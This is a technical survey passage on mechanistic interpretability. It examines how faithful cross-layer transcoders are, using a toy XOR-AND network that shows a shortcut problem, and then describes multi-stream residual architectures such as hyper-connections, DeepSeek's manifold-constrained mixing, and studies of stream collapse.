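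Intervening on a CLT latent is awkward because the latent writes to several layers. In the original model, what layer 3 writes may be a response to what layer 2 has written, so changing both could count the same effect twice. The researchers therefore calculated the altered MLP outputs once, held them fixed over a range of layers, and let the model respond freely only after that range. This makes some of the tests easy to pass. With attention fixed, a latent's direct effect on the next latent in the graph will almost certainly appear, because it follows from the same weights as the arrow between them. A more informative test is whether the predicted effects continue further along the graph.

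Over 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. A broader test applied the same disturbance to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the disagreement grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders gave similar cosine similarities.

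The case studies were less demanding tests because the team usually changed groups of latents, often reversed their sign instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. The results support the main routes in the published examples, but they don't establish that a latent at an early layer and its output ten layers later are connected in the model as they are in the CLT.

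### Two steps that become one

In February 2026, a group of critics showed on a very small network that a CLT can reproduce every activation and still get the route wrong. They set the network's weights by hand, so the correct explanation was known. Its four inputs are each 1 or $-1$, and it determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$:

$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b)\;\mathrm{AND}\;(c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d)$$

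The network has two MLP layers and a residual stream, in which each value has its own coordinate. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

One neuron in the second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

| $a$ and $b$ | $c$ and $d$ | $e + f$ | $g + h$ | Output $i$ |
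|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The critics trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. It used only eight first-layer latents, which together worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final output. The other four corrected the intermediate values when one of the two comparisons was false.

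Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, but the one at the second layer read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and was active only when the output was true, so it had learned the actual second step.

The two explanations predict different results for an intervention. For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the network computes $e = 1$, $g = 1$ and $i = 1$. If the second layer can't read $e$, the sum is 1 and the output falls to 0. In the CLT, the first-layer latent for this input writes $i = 1$ directly, so hiding $e$ makes no difference. However accurately the CLT reconstructs the activations, its graph would mislead anyone who used it to decide where to intervene.

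### The incentive for shortcuts

The critics traced the shortcut to the CLT's training. Once a latent is active at an early layer, letting it write to a later layer adds little to the penalty, while activating a second latent in that later layer adds much more. A TopK rule limits only the number of active latents, so the extra decoder doesn't count toward the limit.

With the $\tanh$ penalty, some of the reduction comes from measuring the length of the joined decoder vector, as in the corresponding penalty for crosscoders. Suppose $c\,z = 1$ and each decoder vector has length 1. Two latents that each write to one layer have a total penalty of $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$, while one latent that writes to both has a penalty of $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$. The reconstruction error doesn't offset this difference, because it doesn't depend on whether the second layer's output is computed from the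 intermediate values or directly from the input.

The shortcut must still be able to produce the right output, and lookup tables grow quickly. If a network checks $n$ pairs, a table with one latent for every true combination needs $2^n$ latents, whereas the two-step network needs $2n + 1$ neurons. For two pairs, that is 4 latents against 5 neurons, but for ten pairs it is 1,024 against 21. The critics accept that such tables may be impossible for many computations in real models. But language models process some phrases so often that a CLT could dedicate a latent to each.

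The critics suggested several remedies but had not systematically tested any of them. One is to add up the decoder lengths for each layer separately. Another is to let each latent write to only the next few layers, which would also reduce the number of decoders. A third is to penalise uneven activity across layers, though this could create spurious latents where a layer does very little.

Ameisen's team suggested a way to save compute that would also rule out the shortcut in the small network. The CLT would learn a single linear map from each layer to the next and apply it to all latents, instead of giving each latent its own decoder for every layer. The total written to the second layer would then be a linear function of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Such a function can't give 0 for $e = 1$ alone, 0 for $g = 1$ alone and 1 for both together, so the CLT would have to use a latent at the second layer.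 The CLT could still carry a persistent feature forward, even one whose direction changes, as long as all features change by the same map.

### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody has a list of the correct steps in a real model to compare a CLT with, so the critics looked for effects that the incentive should have. They trained a CLT on GPT-2 small with 10,000 latents per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active on average. The first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the sum of their losses had similar numbers of active latents at every layer, so the activations don't seem to require the imbalance.

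The imbalance would also arise without shortcuts if many features really appeared early and persisted. A CLT needs only one active latent for such a feature, while per-layer transcoders may need one at every layer.

In Gemma 2 2B, the critics compared published dictionaries on several dozen prompts, including memorised passages and ordinary sentences. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative contribution to the predicted token grew roughly in proportion to depth, whereas with the CLT, nearly all of it came from latents at layers 0 and 1. Part of the difference again comes from how contributions are counted, because an arrow from an early CLT latent includes everything it writes at later layers. The two sets of dictionaries also came from different sources, so they may have differed in more than their decoders.

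The critics' most detailed example is the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders contains latents in late layers that promote any form of "sell". It also contains latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another verb in that form. The verb-list latents were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the critics invented.

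They found no counterpart to these latents in the CLT. Its latents for "sell" drew mainly on latents at the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. A reader would conclude from the per-layer graph that the model combines general grammar with some memory of the licence, but from the CLT graph that it has only memorised the text.

The intervention on the invented licence is good evidence that the model uses something like the verb-form feature, and that the CLT's account leaves it out. It is less clear why. The penalty may have caused the CLT to absorb the feature into earlier latents, or the CLT may have been too small to learn it. The critics say they can't be certain which graph is right, since the per-layer transcoders' graph could include a step that the model doesn't perform.

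### Replies to the criticism

One reader asked the critics to test their small network on inputs other than 1 and $-1$. The reader thought an unfaithful explanation matters only if it makes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The network behaves oddly on such inputs. For example, given $(3, -1, 1, 1)$, it computes $e = 3$ and outputs 2, even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. A lookup table fitted to the 16 normal inputs wouldn't necessarily reproduce this, but the critics didn't report the test.

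They replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs may multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, but an explanation of one would be wrong about the other. This matters to anyone who wants to change the model, because changing the intermediate values would have different effects in the two programs.

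Another reader doubted that the licence example showed more than a CLT missing one feature. The critics answered that the loss function makes such omissions systematic, and said they were working on further cases. Their evidence that CLTs tend to make such omissions is the imbalance across layers and the concentration in the first two, both of which may have other explanations. The licence example is the only case where they examined a missing step closely.

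While training CLTs for Qwen 3 models, a third reader had already tried adding up the decoder lengths and saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers. The shape of the penalty could explain this. In the two-layer example, adding up the lengths raises the penalty for the shared latent from $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$ to $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, still far below the 1.52 for two latents. Because $\tanh$ levels off, the penalty depends mostly on the number of active latents, whichever length is used. The informal result is therefore stronger evidence against adding up the lengths as a remedy than against the incentive itself.

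### Parallel layers and successive steps

A CLT latent that writes to two layers describes the computation well if the layers compute one feature in cross-layer superposition, each adding its part without needing the other's, but not if the second layer turns the first layer's result into something new. The critics propose telling these cases apart by cutting the connection between the layers. Removing a neuron isn't enough, because that could make the output worse in either case.

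If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are what the two MLPs write, the test compares

$$F_2\big(x + F_1(x)\big) \qquad \text{with} \qquad F_2(x)$$

while the first layer's write still reaches the rest of the model. For layers that work in parallel, the two values are about the same. In the small network they differ: with the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the second layer normally writes 1, but it writes 0 if it can't read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

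A changed value shows only that the second layer depends on the first. The second layer may just be amplifying what it reads, and then one latent for both layers would still be a convenient summary. The critics propose comparing the directions of the two writes as well, and they regard a second write largely perpendicular to the first as unambiguous evidence of a separate step. This evidence is not enough, because the second MLP may only be relaying the feature in a new direction. Showing a new step also requires finding inputs on which one write occurs without the other, as happens with $i$ and $e$ when only one of the two comparisons is true.

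### One budget for all layers

Training a CLT also requires deciding how many latents each layer may use. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, let the layers compete for a fixed total. For each token, their method ranks the latents of all layers together by

$$s_i^{k} = \max(\mathrm{enc}_i^{k},\, 0)\;\|v_i^{k}\|$$

where $\mathrm{enc}_i^k$ is the encoder value and $v_i^k$ again joins all of the latent's decoder vectors. The latents with the highest scores stay active.

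A cross-layer transcoder was tested on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 latents per layer. When a TopK rule kept 360 latents active per token across all layers, the transcoder left 27.07% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.64% when the rule kept exactly ten active in each layer. A JumpReLU version left 32.17% unexplained even though it ended up with 452 active latents, and 41.2% of its dictionary was dead, compared with about 3% under either TopK rule. Fixing the total across layers also allowed a faster implementation, which sped up each training step by 2.9 times.

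The budget went mainly to the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct. Layer 16 received the most, with 14.4 active latents on average, and the last layer received 0.9. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low error would suggest, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to how easily early layers can write to later ones. The first layer didn't dominate as it had in GPT-2 small. Even the JumpReLU version, which follows the older method more closely, was most active at layer 16. Training a CLT therefore doesn't always concentrate activity strongly in the first layer, although the sparse last layers fit the critics' account.

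The new rule doesn't remove the incentive for shortcuts, because a latent takes one place in the budget whether it writes to one layer or to 25. The ranking even favours latents that write to many layers. If every decoder vector has length 1 and the encoder values are equal, a latent that writes to 25 layers scores five times as high as one that writes to a single layer.

Averaged over 100 prompts, the replacement score was 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a fixed number of latents per layer and 0.589 for JumpReLU. The completeness scores were close, at 0.902, 0.894 and 0.897 respectively. So more of the computation passes through latents and less through errors, but neither score tests whether the latents follow the model's own steps. The CLT for the small logical network reconstructs everything without error, so it would score 1 on both.

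### How latents relate to neurons

Most of the evidence against CLTs compares them with per-layer transcoders, which may be unfaithful too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the MLP does, by measuring the cosine similarity between their Jacobians. The similarity was only about 0.3 for a per-layer transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. It was the same when using only the latents that each closely match a single neuron, but only about 0.05 when using only the remaining latents.

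The paper also examined two published CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For a latent that reads at layer $k$, it calculated how much of the squared length of the decoder lies in later layers:

$$\frac{\sum_{l > k} \|v^{\,l}\|^2}{\sum_{l \ge k} \|v^{\,l}\|^2}$$

This share tended to be higher for latents that resembled neurons less, with correlations between $-0.59$ and $-0.93$ depending on the layer and model. In late layers, a separate group of neuron-like latents had a share of around 0.5. Based on this and the Jacobian results, the paper tentatively suggests that the connections to later layers aren't faithful to the model.

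A high share is weak evidence by itself. A latent at the first of 16 layers that writes equally to all of them has a share of $15/16$, or 94%, and an equivalent latent at the thirteenth layer has 75%. A persistent feature that many MLPs amplify could produce the same values. A feature computed jointly by neurons in several layers also would not have to resemble any single neuron. The Jacobian comparison is more direct, but it covered only per-layer transcoders and only small changes.

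### Limiting the connections between latents

Each attribution graph applies to a single prompt. To find rules that hold for all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the fixed part of each connection between latents. This is the dot product of the later latent's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier latent's decoder vectors for the layers in between. Many of the largest values joined latents with no apparent relation. With millions of latents sharing one residual stream, some pairs have large products by chance, even if they are never active together. Weighting the connections by how often both latents are active removed many of these unrelated pairs, but it can hide cases in which one latent prevents another from becoming active.

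A separate project tried to remove the unwanted connections during training. It combined CLTs with SAEs for the attention outputs, and gave each pair of latents a switch that training set to on or off for all inputs. One loss term penalised connections that were on, and another kept the sparsely connected version close to the ordinary one. On Pythia-70M, with a median of about 100 connections per latent, many of the latents and connections made sense. But most of the reconstructions were poor, largely because many latents had died. Errors also accumulated from layer to layer, even with every connection switched on.

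Splitting also works against this approach. If the dictionary has separate latents for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later latent that responds to animals needs a connection to each of the three. Fewer connections would make a CLT easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful. In the small logical network, the shortcut runs from a first-layer latent through its own decoder to the second layer. It uses no connection between latents, so a penalty on connections wouldn't discourage it.

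## Models with several residual streams

The methods for relating layers all assume one vector per token, which the residual connection copies unchanged from block to block. Several recent large models instead keep four vectors per token. Learned weights determine how much each block reads from and writes to each vector, and usually also how the vectors mix.

### Hyper-connections

The design comes from ByteDance, where Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, let training set the strength of the connections between layers, which an ordinary residual connection fixes at one. The model first copies the token's embedding into $n$ parallel streams $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with $d$ numbers. Block $l$ then reads a weighted sum of the streams, computes its output $o^l$, and adds a multiple of this output to each stream:

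$$o^l = F^l\Big(\sum_s p_s^l\, x_s^{l-1}\Big), \qquad x_s^{l} = \sum_{r} H_{sr}^l\, x_r^{l-1} + q_s^l\, o^l$$

Here $l$ counts attention and MLP blocks separately, $p^l$ contains the read weights and $q^l$ the write weights. The mixing matrix $H^l$ has only $n \times n$ entries and replaces the plain copy. After the last block, the model sums the streams and applies the usual normalisation and unembedding. With one stream and all weights equal to one, this is an ordinary transformer. The extra computation is small because each block still works on a single vector of $d$ numbers. In the dynamic version, which later models use, the weights also depend on the token's current streams.

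Learned weights don't help without extra streams. In a model with about a billion parameters, the loss was 2.811 with ordinary residual connections, 2.819 with hyper-connections and one stream, and 2.781 with hyper-connections and four streams. Eight streams lowered it only slightly more, to 2.778.

Zhu and colleagues also calculated the weight of each block's output in the input of every later block. In an ordinary transformer these weights all equal one. In their model with four streams, each block's input came mainly from the few blocks just before it and a few at the bottom of the network. The token's embedding contributed to the input of most blocks but not to the final vector. The bottom layers of Oskin's ordinary model had to erase the input token, but in a model with several streams the mixing weights can remove it without any block writing its negative.

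### DeepSeek's constraint on mixing

A vector that block $l$ writes passes through every later mixing matrix, so the effects of these matrices multiply. If each matrix made the vector 10% longer, it would be about 3,000 times as long after 84 blocks. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured peak amplification of this size in a model with 27 billion parameters, whose loss suddenly rose about 12,000 steps into training.

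Manifold-constrained hyper-connections limit amplification by requiring each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and mixing leaves the total across streams unchanged. The product of two such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this holds over any number of blocks. The largest amplification fell from about 3,000 to 1.6. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 53.9, compared with 51.6 for unconstrained hyper-connections and 47.0 for ordinary residual connections.

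The identity matrix is also doubly stochastic and would be perfectly stable, but it lets no information pass between streams. Xie and colleagues wanted to keep this exchange because, in a preliminary test, learned mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total reduction in loss.

To produce a doubly stochastic matrix, the model makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximate, which is why the largest amplification is 1.6 and not exactly 1. Yang and Gao (2026), in *mHC-lite*, avoid the approximation by averaging permutation matrices, which merely reorder the streams. With two streams, for example:

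$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = 0.9\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

### Models that use several streams

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) documents the constrained version in two models with public weights, the 61-layer V4-Pro and the 43-layer V4-Flash, both with four streams. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 53-layer model that also has four streams but modifies the write weights. In DeepSeek's version these weights lie between 0 and 2. The Motif team found that values above 1 repeatedly amplified the blocks' outputs and led to very large activations, so it lowered the upper limit from 2 to 1 over the course of pretraining.

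*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preview of Tencent's Hy4 uses several streams with no mixing. None of these models uses ByteDance's original, unconstrained mixing.

### What happens to a write

Suppose a block writes a feature with strength 1 to stream 1 only, and each later layer mixes the two streams once with the matrix above. Even if no other block touches the feature, it spreads:

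| Layers passed | Strength in stream 1 | Strength in stream 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.244 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

The difference between the two strengths shrinks by a fifth at each layer, so the feature ends up spread almost evenly across the streams. Because a write no longer stays in the stream where the block put it, it would appear to be gradually erased if one looked only at stream 1. Janiak's projection ratio, which measures how much of a write is left, would fall from 1 to 0.82 after two layers in stream 1 but stay at 1 in the sum of the streams.

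The final state is still a sum of the blocks' outputs. If one fixes all the weights at their values from a particular run, unrolling the update gives

$$x_s^{L} = \sum_r \big(H^L \cdots H^1\big)_{sr}\, x_r^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(H^L \cdots H^{l+1} q^l\big)_s\, o^l$$

In each stream, the factor in front of each $o^l$ is a single number, so mixing scales all $d$ coordinates of a write equally. This changes how much of the write each stream holds without rotating it. If feature directions drift in these models, the cause must be either the blocks' own writes or changes in the proportions in which streams combine several writes.

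Splitting a token's logit into contributions becomes even simpler under DeepSeek's constraint. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) separates the streams into their mean and their differences, and proves that the mean behaves exactly as in a residual network. If the model adds up its streams at the end, as in the original design, the mixing matrices drop out:

$$\sum_s x_s^L = n\,x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_s q_s^l\Big)\, o^l$$

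This is the ordinary running sum with a weight on each output. It holds only approximately for DeepSeek's approximate matrices. The total stays constant when each column sums to one, but the rescaling ends with the rows, so the column sums aren't exactly one.

Connections between blocks need more revision. With several streams, one must multiply the virtual weights between two blocks by

$$c_{ij} = (p^{j})^\top H^{j-1} \cdots H^{i+1}\, q^{i}$$

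where $i$ is the earlier block and $j$ the later one. In the example, a block that reads only stream 2 two layers after the write has $c = 0.18$. Since $c$ varies from token to token, the weight matrices alone no longer determine how strongly two blocks are connected. An attribution graph would have to hold these weights fixed, as it already does for attention and normalisation. An intervention that changes a stream can also change the weights themselves, because the model computes them from the streams.

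The phrase "the activation at layer 12" is also less clear. An SAE could read the sum of the streams, a single stream, or all four joined into one vector, which in V4-Flash would have 16,384 numbers.

### Stream collapse

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) investigated whether small language models use all their streams in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*. Their main model has 12 layers, about 120 million parameters and four streams, which it mixes by Yang and Gao's method. The streams start as identical copies, and relabeling them along with their weights would not change what the model computes, so any difference in their roles must develop during training.

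In the trained model, one stream supplied most of what the blocks read and received most of what they wrote. Its vector also grew much longer than the others. Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that the imbalance reinforces itself, because a stream that receives more writes grows longer and so contributes more to what later blocks read. They call the result "stream collapse".

After the earliest blocks, the mixing matrices stayed close to the identity. When the team fixed them to the identity except in every sixth layer, the main model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly from 26.22 to 25.93. A 24-layer model's perplexity barely changed on the same kind of text, going from 24.51 to 24.54, but rose from 50.95 to 55.15 on a different corpus. Mixing may therefore have some use that the first comparison doesn't show.

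The team then trained crosscoders on the main model. Each crosscoder covered the four streams at one layer, rather than several layers, so each latent had a decoder vector for every stream. They assigned each latent to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. Most latents belonged to one stream in the earliest layers and to another from layer 4 onwards, which also dominated reading and writing.

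This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule assigns each latent to the stream where its decoder vector is longest. Suppose a latent represents a feature that is present in all four streams, but the vectors in one stream are three times as long. Unless the researchers first scale each stream separately, the latent's decoder vector will also be about three times as long there, and the rule will assign the latent to that stream. The count may then reflect only the difference in length already found. Even when the decoder lengths are nearly equal, such as 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the rule assigns the whole latent to the first stream.

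The imbalance found with four streams also appeared in models with 2, 8 and 16 streams that used DeepSeek's mixing. It was strongest with two streams and milder with 16.

To counter the collapse, Alimaskina and colleagues proposed Learned Stream Scaling. Instead of starting with exact copies, the model multiplies the embedding $x$ entry by entry with a learned vector for each stream:

$$x_s^0 = x \odot h_s$$

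The entries of $h_s$ start out almost equal, so the streams differ only slightly at first. The change adds 3,072 parameters to the main model. It made the lengths of the streams much more even and lowered the perplexity from 26.22 to 25.65, a drop of about 0.022 in loss. Five runs of the unmodified model with different random seeds differed by only about 0.003, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain persisted with two and four times as much training text.

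It is less certain that the gain comes from better use of mixing. If it does, fixing most of the mixing matrices to the identity should make the modified models perform worse. With DeepSeek's mixing, doing so raised the larger model's perplexity from 22.78 to 24.35 but lowered the smaller model's from 26.08 to 25.74.

### One shared channel or several

Larger models also seem to mix their streams very little. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) measured all 86 blocks of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and reports selective routing and near-identity mixing. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters and got a loss of 1.659 with DeepSeek's mixing, 1.660 with no mixing, and 1.678 with ordinary residual connections.

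Zhang and colleagues found that either learned read and write weights or unconstrained mixing is enough to match DeepSeek's design. This is consistent with the preliminary test, in which mixing brought most of the benefit. That test added the read and write weights only after unconstrained mixing, so it couldn't show whether the weights would have been enough without mixing.

Without mixing, whatever a block writes stays in the streams it wrote to. The four streams then act like one ordinary residual stream that is four times as wide, except that each block must write the same vector, scaled differently, to each quarter. This wider stream can still be described as a shared channel, whether or not one quarter dominates.

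If one stream dominated, the model would be even closer to an ordinary transformer, because its blocks would communicate mainly through a single vector of $d$ numbers. But a vector with a small norm can still carry important information, and Alimaskina and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing the weaker streams. Zhu's results also suggest that the extra streams help, because a model with only one stream did no better than an ordinary transformer. The extra streams may be useful mainly in the first few layers, or mainly during training.

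In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) removed streams from a model with 781 million parameters and DeepSeek's mixing. They set two of the four streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the output probabilities this undid. The least effective restoration undid 58% of the change on average, and the most effective undid 84%. This suggests that no single stream carried nearly everything, because restoring another stream in its absence should then have undone almost none of the change. Streams 0 and 2 could largely stand in for each other, while restoring stream 3 without stream 1 undid more of the change than the reverse.

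This model had not collapsed the way the smaller ones had, but its streams were partly redundant. The result may not apply to stronger models, since this one answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts well enough to pass the team's knowledge check.

Streams can also act as a single channel if they hold nearly the same content. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) added two or four streams to the text encoder ModernBERT and trained it to find relevant documents by matching both words and meaning. When both tasks read from all the streams, the streams stayed highly similar at every depth. When each task had its own streams, the streams for different tasks diverged only in the last layers. This separation improved retrieval, and still did so when the team fixed the mixing between streams to the identity,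 so the improvement came from what the blocks read and wrote.
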